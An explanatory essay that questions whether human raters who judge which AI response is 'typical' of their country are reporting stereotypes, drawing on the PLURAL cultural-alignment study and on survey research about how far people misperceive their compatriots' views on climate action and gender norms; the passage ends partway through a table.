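# When raters judge what their society values, do they report stereotypes instead?

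## What is a rater asked to report about a whole society?

In AI research, cultural alignment is the degree to which the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit the values of the society that uses it. Researchers began studying it after finding that models lean towards Western values. This matters when someone in Japan or Brazil asks a model for advice about work, marriage or ageing parents. To check a model's fit with a country, researchers can compare its answers with national surveys or ask residents to judge them. But people often misjudge what their compatriots think. If raters share the same mistaken view of their country, they could prefer a model that matches that view over one that matches what people there actually value.

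### One choice, three questions

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked raters in Japan to choose between two responses to a workplace situation. A senior job that suits your skills opens up in your company, but applying would put you in direct competition with several coworkers. One response is to apply assertively and prepare to compete, since a strong candidate should take the opportunity. The other is to hold back, since applying could create tension and damage relationships at work. Choosing between two responses like this is called a *pairwise comparison*.

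The meaning of a rater's choice between responses depends on the question. Agarwal and colleagues asked raters which response better fit their own values and which was "more typical of values commonly held in Japan". A researcher could also ask which response people in Japan would approve of, which Agarwal and colleagues did not ask.

Suppose that in some country 60 of every 100 adults would apply for a job in open competition with their team, and 40 would hold back. A rater from the 40 should answer "hold back" when asked for a personal preference, but "apply" when asked which response fits the values of most people there. Now suppose that 70 of the 100 think less of a colleague who competes openly with the team: all 40 who would hold back, and 30 of those who would apply. Those 30 want the job themselves but still resent a rival who goes for it. If the question is which response most people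 approve of, the correct answer is "hold back", even for a rater who would apply and knows that most others would too.

Research in Japan suggests that people's own preferences can differ from what they think others value. Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2014) described two people to Japanese and American participants, one typically independent and the other typically interdependent, meaning attentive to relationships and to fitting in. Participants in both countries wanted to act like the independent person, but only the Japanese participants expected others to think better of the interdependent one. In *Interdependence in a Japanese cultural context*, Hashimoto (2019) also asked Japanese university students how they described themselves publicly. They privately preferred independence, but expected interdependence from others and publicly described themselves as interdependent. *Interdependence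 as a self-sustaining set of beliefs* (Hashimoto, 2011) argued that interdependence in Japan is better understood as a shared cultural belief than as something individuals personally value.

Students don't represent Japan as a whole, and people who like independence in general may not choose it when it brings them into conflict with the person at the next desk. But one of the Japanese raters in *PLURAL*, invited to explain the answers to the two questions, made the same distinction, writing that Japanese society stresses harmony and unity while the rater personally cares more about individual expression. The rater may be in a minority and describing Japan accurately. Most Japanese people could also write the same thing, in which case they would be describing their own values correctly but misjudging what their society values.

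### Terms

An *own-view question* is about what the respondent personally values or prefers. A *typicality question* is about which answer is more typical of the values held in the respondent's country. Own-view answers from a representative sample give an estimate of the *actual distribution*, the shares of a population that hold each view (60 and 40 in the example). Respondents may not be fully truthful about themselves, but they don't have to guess what other people think. A typicality question does require that guess, so the answer expresses a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe or value.

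A *perceived norm* is what people believe most others in their society think, do or approve of, whether or not they are right. Suppose people in the example country believe, on average, that only 35 in 100 would apply. The perceived norm is then to hold back. The *perception gap* is the difference between the actual share holding a view and the share people believe hold it, which here is 25 percentage points. A *national stereotype* is a widely shared belief about what the typical member of a nation is like, such as the belief that Japanese people put harmony first.

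The word "norm" also has two meanings. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguish the *descriptive norm*, what most people do, from the *injunctive norm*, what most people approve or disapprove of. They argue that people easily confuse the two because what others approve of is often what others do. In research on values, the descriptive norm also has to cover what most people think.

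Littering can be common even where most people disapprove of it. Cialdini and colleagues observed 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage, each of whom found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. In alternating two-hour blocks, the researchers either cleaned the floor or scattered rubbish on it. In the clean garage 11% dropped the handbill on the ground, and in the dirty one 41% did. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew attention to the floor, the figures were 6% and 54%. Public disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, but the evidence about what people do in that garage changed. A visitor to the dirty garage could truthfully report that littering was typical there and that hardly anyone approved of it.

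Some surveys of national culture ask separately what people in a society are like and what they should be like. GLOBE, a research programme that questioned more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, has one set of items on how assertive people are and another on how assertive they should be. The promotion scenario comes from a test built on GLOBE's framework. Across societies, the "are" and "should be" scores correlated negatively on seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions, so the choice of question can reverse the order in which countries rank. The reason is in dispute. Geert Hofstede, who also researched national cultures, blamed the questionnaire, arguing that respondents cannot describe what people do independently of their own values. If Hofstede is right, careful wording alone will not keep raters' values out of their descriptions.

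### What "typical" can mean

Even when a researcher rules out approval and asks only for a description of the country, a rater can interpret "typical" in many ways. The table uses the same population throughout, in which 60 people would apply and 40 would hold back.

| Sense of "typical" | Further fact about the country | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The majority view | None needed | Apply |
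| The average | On a scale from 1 (certainly hold back) to 7 (certainly apply), the 60 answer 5 and the 40 answer 1. The mean is 3.4, below the midpoint of 4 | Hold back |
| What distinguishes the country | In a comparison country only 20 in 100 would hold back, so holding back is twice as common here | Hold back |
| A common ideal | 90 in 100 agree that a good colleague puts the team first, though only 40 would act on it | Hold back |

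So a rater who answers "hold back" may know about the 60/40 split. A researcher who takes the majority view as the standard would record an error, even though the rater has only used the word in another of its ordinary senses. This could explain some of the apparent misperception in typicality ratings, but a choice between two responses doesn't show how much.

The distinctive sense is ambiguous because it depends on an unstated comparison. The example country stands out for applying when compared with a neighbour where 60 in 100 would hold back. A Japanese rater with the United States in mind and one with South Korea in mind could therefore give different answers even if they agreed about what Japan is like. Psychologists have long linked typicality to distinctiveness. Rosch and Mervis held that the most prototypical members of a category share the least with other categories, and they expected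 that, for concrete objects, these members would also share the most with their own category. A robin, for example, has much in common with other birds and little with fish. National values don't reliably follow this pattern, because most attitudes are found in every country and only the proportions differ.

Economists have put the idea into a formula. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, call a type *representative* of a group when it is more frequent there than in a comparison group, and they measure this with the ratio

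Pr(type | group) / Pr(type | comparison group).

Their standard example is the belief that Floridians are elderly. Only about 17% are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, much as in the rest of the United States. But Florida's share exceeds the national share most in the over-65 bracket, so older people come to mind first.

In the example country, the ratio is 40/20 = 2 for holding back and 60/80 = 0.75 for applying. In one version of the model, people multiply each true share by its ratio, raised to a power that sets the strength of the distortion, and then rescale the results to add up to one. How strongly actual raters distort has to be measured, but with a power of 1, used here only for illustration, holding back gets 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 and applying gets 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. The rater then believes that 0.80/1.25, or 64%, would hold back, so a real difference between two countries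 has made a minority look like a majority. This rater has a false belief about the numbers and is not just using "typical" in an unexpected sense.

People's ideals also influence what they judge to be typical. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked one group of online participants how many hours of television a person watches in a day on average, another group how many would be ideal, and a third how many are normal. The mean answers were 4.00, 2.34 and 3.03. In 14 of 20 areas of life, the "normal" figure fell between the average and the ideal. In another experiment, participants rated descriptions of grandmothers, dogs, hospitals and other familiar things. They judged an example more prototypical the more average and the more ideal it was. For instance, they rated a sweet grandmother who tells stories and knits as more prototypical than a more average one who is occasionally grumpy.

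The ideal need not exist. Barsalou (2026), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, which seem more typical the closer they come to zero calories, although hardly any food has none. According to Barsalou, ideals also help structure social categories. None of this research had people judge a nation's values, so it cannot settle how raters read a typicality question, but it makes it plausible that a rater who picks the harmonious response is partly reporting what a good member of the society would do.

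The wording in *PLURAL* narrows the options somewhat. "Commonly held" suggests that raters should consider how many people hold a value. Agarwal and colleagues also told raters to think about Japan overall, and that these values might differ from their own. They did not say whether a small majority should outweigh a minority with stronger feelings, or which other countries, if any, raters should have in mind.

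### Stereotypes can be accurate

A rater who relies on a national stereotype may still be right. Bordalo and colleagues criticise a sociological tradition as too narrow because it treats stereotypes as incorrect and derogatory generalisations. The belief that the Dutch are tall, for example, is roughly accurate. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, so the stereotype of the red-headed Irish is inaccurate, though it starts from a real difference between the Irish and others. Bordalo and colleagues argue that stereotypes are most reliable when groups differ a great deal, and least reliable when groups are similar and differ mainly in how common some rare type is. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary of the evidence, that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate."

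"Japanese people would hold back" could thus be a stereotype and also be true of most Japanese people. When we call a model's response stereotyped, we describe where the idea comes from or how widely it circulates. We need evidence about the actual distribution to determine whether the response misrepresents the country.

### How a rating reaches a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. They then usually tune it on preferences, using triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response raters would choose, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and makes each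 preferred response more probable relative to the dispreferred one, while keeping the language model fairly close to its starting point. Both methods also change responses to prompts that nobody rated. Suppose developers took their preferred responses from a typicality question, and raters had chosen "hold back" in a country where 60 in 100 people would apply for a promotion. The tuned model would learn to advise holding back, and probably in other situations too.

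Researchers can also use ratings to test models. They show raters one response from each of two models, without saying which model wrote which, and count how often raters choose each model's response. The count doesn't change either model, but researchers use it to report which one is closer to the country's values, and it may influence which one other developers imitate. Agarwal and colleagues used typicality ratings only for this kind of test. They built their training data from survey respondents' answers about their own values.

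## How do current evaluations of AI models use these judgments?

To build PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, totaling 156,658 respondents. They kept the questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient, and dropped those about how things are, such as whether elections are fair. They then picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

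Next they had language models turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas. A model used the answers and a short profile of the respondent to write a question that person might ask a chatbot, a response consistent with the answers, and a response that contradicted them. A further step expanded both responses to the usual length of a chatbot's advice. The process produced about 500,000 synthetic preference triplets. The researchers read 50 of them and judged 49 faithful to the survey, though they noticed slips such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Faithful triplets also reproduce unwelcome views. If a respondent strongly believed that men have more right to a job than women, the response consistent with their answers supports that view.

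Agarwal and colleagues used the triplets to tune a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of five countries. Another language model then scored the responses from 1 to 7 on traits such as assertiveness. The tuned models' average scores were 16% to 28% closer to their countries' GLOBE scores than the original model's were. The researchers then used human raters.

### What the raters chose

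The 176 raters came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. 104 of them, in India, Brazil and Japan, compared the tuned model with the original. The other 72, in India and Brazil only, compared the tuned model with a copy of the original trained on the Community Alignment dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes this dataset, which records participants' own preferences in five countries, not including Japan.

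Each rater saw ten scenarios from a pool of 36. For each scenario, they compared one response from each model, shown in random order, and answered the typicality question about their own country. The table gives the estimated probability that a rater chose the PLURAL-tuned response, where .50 means no preference.

| Country | Against the original model | Against Community Alignment training |
|---|---|---|
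| India | .72 (p < .001) | .62 (p < .01) |
| Brazil | .58 (not significant) | .52 (not significant) |
| Japan | .71 (p < .001) | No comparison |
| Overall | .66 (p < .001) | .57 (not significant) |

The statistical model behind these figures accounts for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same scenario. Raters in India and Japan clearly favoured the tuned model over the original. In Brazil the difference could be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that evaluators in all three countries found the tuned model more representative.

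The .72 is the probability that raters choose the tuned model's response as the more typical one, which depends on what they believe most Indians value. It is a poor measure of how many Indians hold the values in that response. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in a country agree with a response, and every rater knows this. All the raters should then choose that response, and the probability would be 1. If they all wrongly believed that only 40 agree, it would be 0.

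Agarwal and colleagues took their 36 scenarios from a benchmark of 900, choosing the ones where the automated scores of the two models' responses differed most. They argue that this makes differences in values easier to see without favouring either model, because a high score on assertiveness is no better than a low one. That seems right, but the results cover only the 4% of scenarios on which the models were furthest apart. Someone who asked the two models an ordinary question would probably notice less of a difference.

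A bigger problem is that the tuned models were so similar. Across the nine GLOBE dimensions, the target countries differed from one another by 0.494 points on average, but the models tuned for them differed by only 0.089, about 18% as much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the tuning method, because another method preserved up to 30% of the differences between countries. Indian and Japanese raters never judged each other's models. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether raters recognised their own country's values or liked something all the tuned models had in common, such as a general move away from how the original model responded.

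### Why the researchers asked about the country

The raters were not a cross-section of their countries' populations. Of the 68 in India, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Of the 75 in Brazil, 57 were men and 41 were under 30. Neither group included anyone aged 60 or over. The 33 raters in Japan were more mixed by gender, with 20 men, 12 women and one person who preferred not to say. Only three were under 30, and 14 were 50 or older.

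Agarwal and colleagues asked a typicality question mainly because representative panels are hard to recruit for a small study. The personal preferences of a few dozen young men are a poor guide to what Indians value, but a young man can know that most other Indians disagree with him. Agarwal and colleagues also cite social scientists who treat national culture as a tendency of a whole population, from which any individual may differ. The researchers acknowledge that the question reduces the bias from their sample but doesn't eliminate it.

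The bias remains because what raters know about their country depends on where they learned it. A student in a big city may know well what other students think about arranged marriage but have little idea what people in villages think. The typicality question therefore makes raters' own values matter less and their knowledge of other people matter more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate that knowledge is, which PLURAL's human evaluation did not measure.

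Agarwal and colleagues added the own-view question to help raters keep their own views apart from their country's. They don't report the results because they consider the sample too small to estimate what a population values. That is a reasonable worry about national estimates, but because the same people answered both questions, the results would still show how often raters considered themselves untypical. If Indian raters chose the tuned model's response 72% of the time as typical of India but only half the time for themselves, that difference would need explaining.

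### What did raters respond to?

Raters could also explain their choices in a comment. One scenario was about organising a family reunion. A baseline model's advice was to pick a regular date for it, while the tuned model proposed a WhatsApp group to keep everyone in touch. One rater called the WhatsApp suggestion "quintessentially Indian", explaining that the app keeps extended families in India together. Another rater recognised the Japanese virtue of *ganbari*, doing one's best, and a Brazilian rater mentioned collective benefit and equity.

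Agarwal and colleagues take the comments as signs that the tuned model is grounded in each culture, but the WhatsApp comment may reflect only the mention of the app. A family that sets a recurring date for its reunions also cares about staying close. The other suggestion seemed Indian because of WhatsApp, which is a familiar part of Indian life but not a value. A model could learn to mention WhatsApp without getting better at representing what Indians think about family. The training data would give it plenty of such material, since the researchers found references to Rabindranath Tagore, Indian digital services and Brazilian job sites in the triplets.

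Constant contact with aunts and cousins may be what distinguishes Indian family life from that of families who gather once a year, in which case the rater was responding to a value after all. The researchers quote only a handful of comments, so we can't tell how often a detail like this decided a rating. I would treat these comments as a reason to test for the effect by giving raters responses with the same advice but different cultural details.

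### Personal choices and social approval

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people about themselves and about others, and reported both sets of answers. Their test, PACT, uses situations where local custom conflicts with what someone would like to do. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India can wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot.

The 200 participants, recruited on Prolific in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, gave 4,098 valid judgments on 63 scenarios. Some scenarios took place in the participant's own country, others in a nearby or distant one. Participants chose what they would personally do, and then what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The second question is about approval (the injunctive norm), whereas PLURAL's raters judged which values are common. The table shows how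 often participants chose the personal preference over the custom.

| Participants' country | Would do it themselves | Think most people would find it appropriate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

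A guest can start eating early while knowing that the other guests disapprove, so the table doesn't show that Brazilians are more relaxed about etiquette than they think other Brazilians are. To find a perception gap, the researchers would have had to ask participants whether they themselves found the behaviour appropriate, and compare those answers with what participants expected from others. The table also combines scenarios at home and abroad, so it doesn't measure what Brazilians think of Brazil.

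The differences don't follow the usual ranking of countries by individualism either. The United States scores highest of the five countries on Hofstede's scale, yet American participants held themselves to custom slightly more often than they thought others would require. Borah and colleagues suggest that people may choose the polite option even when they don't think it's required.

The instructions also described one option as following the local expectation and the other as following the actor's preference, so a participant who knew nothing about Indian dinners could still work out which option was customary. PLURAL's raters had no such labels and had to rely on their own knowledge.

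Participants agreed with each other least when they judged scenarios from their own country. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share who chose the more popular option, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70. They link this result to older research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others. Participants judging their own country often recognised the custom but felt free to ignore it. When they imagined themselves in a distant country, they tended to defer to whatever custom the scenario named.

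Group size could explain part of this pattern. Two people choosing at random score 0.75 on this measure on average, because half the time they agree completely and otherwise they split evenly. A large group choosing at random scores close to 0.50. If more participants judged each home scenario than each foreign one, agreement at home would look lower for that reason alone. If the finding holds up, it matters for typicality ratings, because raters are asked about their own country, and PACT's participants were most divided about theirs. It would also mean that people may agree about a foreign country because they don't know the exceptions.

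Borah and colleagues also compared people's answers with those of six language models. They checked whether each model reproduced the share of people who chose each option, rather than treating the majority's choice as the correct answer. Qwen, an open model from China, often sided with the human majority. But on questions about appropriateness, its answers differed from the human shares by an average of 21.5 percentage points, the largest gap of any model when none had a persona to imitate. The models were also poor at recognising which scenarios divided people, with a correlation between human and model uncertainty of at most 0.24. A forced choice between two responses, as in PLURAL, can't reveal this kind of failure, because a model that always sides with a 60% majority could score perfectly without ever reflecting the views of the other 40%.

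### Asking people what matters in their culture

Researchers can also ask people for their own priorities instead of having them guess what their compatriots would say. *Cultural Authenticity* (Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used answers from people in nine countries to an open question about which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they consider most important.

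The answers came from a larger survey of 5,629 adults in 13 countries. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as nationally representative, but the age tables give some reason for caution. In Japan, for example, 80% of respondents were under 35.

A language model sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, architecture and religious rituals. The researchers call the categories' shares of a country's total its *cultural importance vector*. Architecture and physical spaces had by far the largest share, at 45% on average and 56% in Japan. Values, norms, beliefs and morality together made up about 7%. Some of this is due to how the model sorted the answers. One Japanese answer listed shrines, temples, visits to family graves and the Buddhist festival of Obon, and the model counted it towards architecture,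 events, customs and values, but not religious rituals.

The wording of the question also encouraged people to speak for the nation. One French participant answered with the baguette, the beret and snails. The participant may have been joking or sincere, but a tourist would say the same. Asking what "you" consider important makes the answer personal, while asking about "your culture" brings to mind things that everyone associates with the country. An own-view question about work or marriage is less prone to this problem, because respondents can answer it without thinking about their nationality.

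The researchers then had three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe each country, and compared the categories in their descriptions with the importance vectors. All three covered the categories much more evenly than people did. Their errors were also nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.97, which the researchers attribute to a bias that the models share. But each error is the model's share for a category minus the human share, which is the same for all three models. Any model that gives every category similar weight will therefore have its largest error on architecture, and three such models will have highly correlated errors. People also wrote only a few words, while the models wrote long descriptions with room for every category. The comparison shows that models and people emphasise different things, but it is weaker evidence that models describe countries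 from a tourist's perspective.

Other researchers use local judgments to check their materials, sometimes from very few people. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), for each country, two university students who had grown up there decided whether norms written by a language model were "culturally representative", which is a typicality judgment. In some countries they approved every norm. In *CuBEs* (2026), at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures read conversations and chose the answers that best matched their own judgment. They didn't have to speak for anyone else, though five people are still a small sample of a culture.

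### Predicting what other people would say

Researchers studying offensive language had already asked people to rate on someone else's behalf. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) showed American Democrats, Republicans and Independents more than 2,000 YouTube comments on cable news videos. Participants rated how offensive they found each comment and predicted how offensive people with other political identities would find it, which the researchers called *vicarious offence*.

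Weerasooriya and colleagues had asked every group for its own reactions, so they could check the groups' predictions about one another. Democrats and Independents predicted each other reasonably well, but both did badly at predicting Republicans. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other two groups. Yet Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most about what offends Republicans. The researchers point out that a moderation team of Democrats and Independents would judge these comments consistently and still misrepresent Republicans.

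These participants were predicting their political opponents, which may well be harder than describing one's own country, but the motive for the method was similar to PLURAL's. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) explains that if one group can reliably represent another, researchers need fewer raters from the group that is harder to recruit. In its reanalysis of the same data, Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when giving their own, which matches the pattern in PACT.

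Raters seem to judge people slightly more accurately when they share a background with them. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators tried to identify the emotions that writers had reported in their own posts. When the researchers grouped emotions into broad categories, annotators who were demographically similar to the writer identified a median of 60% of these emotions, compared with 56% for other annotators. However, reading one person's emotions from a post is a different task from estimating what a country values.

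More recently, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) put the difference between giving one's own judgment and predicting a group's into a formula. Let Y_h(x) be the judgment that person h gives of an item x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The view of a group g is then the average over its members:

f*(x, g) = E[Y_h(x)], for h drawn at random from g.

In the promotion example, the item is the advice to apply. Y is 1 for the 60 people who would apply and 0 for the 40 who would hold back, so f* is 0.6. An own-view answer is a value of Y, and a typicality rating is a guess at whether f* is above one half.

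Weerasooriya and colleagues could work out how far off the estimates were because they also had the judgments of the people concerned. Agarwal and colleagues had estimates from Indians about India, but no representative sample of Indians had judged the same responses for themselves.

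## How wrong are people about their compatriots' attitudes?

Economists and psychologists have measured perception gaps on topics from tax evasion to climate change. Their results give some idea of how wrong a rater's beliefs about a whole country may be.

### Errors across many topics

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers in which researchers asked people outside the laboratory what they believed about others. The papers contain more than a million observations and cover 434 separate perceptions, such as how large the immigrant population is or how many fellow students gave to charity. Of the 81 papers, 53 had the data needed for the main analysis.

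The papers measured perceptions in different units, including percentages, incomes and points on an opinion scale. To compare them, Bursztyn and Yang counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. More than half of the respondents guessed correctly for only 20% of the perceptions, and more than three-quarters guessed incorrectly for over 30%.

Bursztyn and Yang didn't require a paper to report misperceptions, but they suspect that journals prefer papers that do. People may therefore do better on topics that nobody has written about. A low share of correct guesses also doesn't mean that people err in the same direction. If guesses formed a bell curve centred on the truth, their average would be correct, but only 38% of them would fall within half a standard deviation of the truth.

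The direction of the errors is more informative. For each perception, Bursztyn and Yang counted the respondents who overestimated the truth and those who underestimated it, then divided the larger number by the smaller. The two groups were balanced, with a ratio of 1, in only about 10% of cases. The ratio was above 1.5 in about 80% of cases and above 2.5 in almost half. In the United States, more than 11 people overestimated the share of immigrants for every one who underestimated it. Because the larger number is always divided by the smaller, chance alone pushes the ratio slightly above 1, but in a large sample it won't produce a ratio close to 2.5.

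In the eight papers that allow the comparison, respondents were also usually more accurate about people like themselves than about other groups, and their errors about their own group were less one-sided. Democrats, for example, were 42% more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. Five of the eight papers are about American parties, so it's less certain that the same holds for city dwellers and villagers, who are treated as one group in questions about a whole country.

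In 17 papers, researchers also recorded what respondents themselves thought or did, which usually correlated positively with what they believed about others. Among university students in Switzerland, the correlation between donating to a charitable fund and the estimated share of others who donated was 0.38. The correlation was negative when the question was about an opposing group. Bursztyn and Yang do not determine the direction of influence, since people may also adopt views they think are common.

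Either way, this weakens the case for typicality questions in *PLURAL*, whose Indian raters were mostly young men. If they base their guesses about other Indians partly on themselves, those guesses still reflect their own values.

### Paying to fight climate change

The widest comparison comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 129,902 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They then said that 100 other people in the country were getting the same questions, and asked how many of them would be willing to give that much.

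Worldwide, 69% of respondents were willing, but on average they guessed that only 43% of their compatriots were. Most respondents (81%) guessed too low for their country, and 73% did so by more than 10 points. The share willing ranged from 30% in Egypt to 93% in Myanmar. The average guess was below the actual share in all 125 countries, although in one of them the difference could be due to chance. The gap was smallest in Egypt, at 3 points, and largest in Guinea, at 44.

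The global gap depends on how countries are weighted. Andre and colleagues weighted each country by its population and put the gap at 26 points. Their average therefore counts the United States (a gap of 15 points) and Pakistan (17) much more than Guinea or Mali, where the gap is about 44. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used the same survey to test language models' predictions. They weighted all countries equally and put the gap at 28.7 points.

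Andre and colleagues give a third figure, 29 points, which keeps the population weights but leaves out anyone who answered only one of the two questions. Among all Indians who said whether they would pay, 64% were willing, compared with 72% of those who also guessed about others, so the Indians who offered no guess were evidently much less willing to pay. Leaving them out hardly changes the average guess, so it widens India's gap from 28 to 35 points.

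Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, so some people may have exaggerated. Andre and colleagues had checked this in the United States by letting people divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more than those who said they wouldn't. The answer therefore predicts behaviour, but not all of the 69% would necessarily pay every month. The second question was about how many people *are* willing, not how many would say so. Someone who guessed 43% may have suspected, perhaps rightly, that people are more generous in interviews than with their money. Some of the 26-point gap could therefore come from error in people's answers about themselves.

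People also misjudge climate opinions that involve no payment. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, asked 3,653 adults in 11 countries, including Brazil, India and Japan, whether humans cause climate change and how many of their compatriots think so. Respondents in every country underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. In the same two countries, the gaps for opinions that involve payment were larger, at 36.5 and 24.7 points.

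### Women's work and women in leadership

People everywhere underestimated their compatriots' support for climate action, but with gender norms the direction of the error can change. In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 66,214 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries. Each respondent heard one of two statements, chosen at random: that women should be free to work outside the home, or that government and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. Respondents said whether they agreed, then guessed how many of 100 random men and how many of 100 random women in their country would agree.

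| Statement | Average agreement | Error about everyone (points) | Error about men | Error about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to work | 91.3% | −20.6 | −28.6 | −13.1 |
| Priority for leadership | 66.6% | −9.0 | −17.6 | less than 1 |

People underestimated support for women's freedom to work in all 60 countries, by between 7 points in Indonesia and 33 in Tanzania. They underestimated support for giving women priority for leadership jobs in some countries and overestimated it in others. In India, 93.5% were in favour, and people guessed about 30 points too low. In Poland, where most people were against it, they guessed 20 points too high. In general, people underestimated support for this priority in countries with less gender equality and overestimated it in the most equal ones.

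The near-zero error about women in the table is an average in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so it doesn't show that people know what women think about hiring for leadership. Poles overestimated women's support by 33 points, while people in many less equal countries underestimated it. There is better evidence of accuracy in the most gender-equal third of countries, where people judged men's support almost correctly. But that result is also an average over many countries, and people there greatly overestimated women's support.

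In some cases, people mistake a majority view for a minority one. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) note that more than 80% of men in Tanzania and Turkey support women's freedom to work, but people there believe that most men oppose it. People in Canada make the opposite mistake, believing that almost 70% of women want priority in hiring for leadership jobs when most don't.

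Bursztyn had found a similar error in Saudi Arabia in 2020, working with Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott. They asked young married men whether women should be able to work outside the home, and what they thought other men would say. The vast majority were in favour, but they substantially underestimated how many other men were. Telling some of the men the true figure made them more willing to help their wives look for a job, so some husbands may hold back because they overestimate other men's opposition.

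People in the same country can misjudge their compatriots slightly on one topic and badly on another. Indonesians were off by only about 7 points on women's freedom to work and on the causes of climate change, but by 36.5 points on willingness to pay. Using their error on one of these questions to correct their answers to the others would often make those answers less accurate.

### Policies and values

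*PLURAL* is about values, whereas the two global surveys mostly asked about policies and payments. Bursztyn and colleagues draw the same distinction, and chose concrete policies over what they call "deep values", such as whether people think women and men are equally qualified to lead. The study in Bursztyn and Yang's review that comes closest to testing values is from 2012, and asked American liberals and conservatives to judge the moral values of their own side and the other. Accuracy on its many items varied across most of the review's range, from fairly accurate to among the least accurate.

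People might judge their compatriots' values more accurately than their views on policy, because they see how their neighbours raise children and treat their parents but rarely hear what they think about hiring quotas. They might also judge values less accurately, since polls regularly report support for policies but seldom report how many people put tradition first. The climate gap is therefore a reason to measure the error of *PLURAL*'s raters before relying on their answers, though its size can't be used to estimate that error.

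### Are the guesses just noise?

People asked over the phone how many of 100 strangers agree with a statement have little reason to think hard, and careless answers could produce a gap even if they knew their country well. If 95% of people agree, a random guess between 0 and 100 will probably be much too low, and if everyone agrees, no guess can be too high. Support for women's freedom to work is close to 100% in several countries, including the United States, so carelessness may explain part of the 20.6-point gap.

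A drift of guesses towards 50% can't explain the climate results. In 11 of the 125 countries, fewer than half of the respondents were willing to pay. Such a drift would have made guesses too high there, but the average guess was too low in all 11. In Israel, 37% were willing and people guessed 20%. In Japan, where almost exactly half were willing, the average guess was 24%.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to remove the errors either. Bursztyn and colleagues offered about 500 people in Texas money for good guesses about American men's and women's support for giving women priority in leadership hiring. Participants still put men's support about 11 points too low and women's about 18 points too high, the same pattern as in the global survey. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, studies that paid for accuracy found about as many wrong guesses as studies that didn't, but this evidence is weaker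 because the paid and unpaid studies also differed in topic.

The own-view answers could be the faulty half of the comparison. If people claim to support women's freedom to work because it sounds good, the guesses may be closer to the truth than the supposed actual distribution. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They asked some respondents how many people "will say that they agree" and others how many "will truly agree". The guesses were nearly the same, so respondents didn't expect their compatriots to lie.
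- In most countries, people's stated views didn't depend on whether a man or a woman interviewed them.
- In an American experiment with 1,006 people, some answered in a way that mixed chance into each reply, so that nobody could tell what an individual thought. Support for priority in leadership hiring was 35% with one method and 32% with the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

In Saudi Arabia, the researchers also hid individual answers inside a group total and found no sign that men had overstated their support. These checks make the gender results more trustworthy than the climate results, for which respondents were asked about a hypothetical payment.

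### Wrong level, right order

A country's average guess can be far too low and still be informative about that country. Guesses can be wrong in *level*, meaning they are too high or too low overall, or in *ranking*, meaning they put countries or views in the wrong order. The table shows both errors for the climate question in five countries, including the three where *PLURAL* recruited raters.

| Country | Willing to pay | Average guess | Gap (points) | Respondents who think at least half are willing |
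|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 92.8% | 60.2% | 32.6 | 52.2% |
| Brazil | 67.3% | 42.6% | 24.7 | 29.5% |
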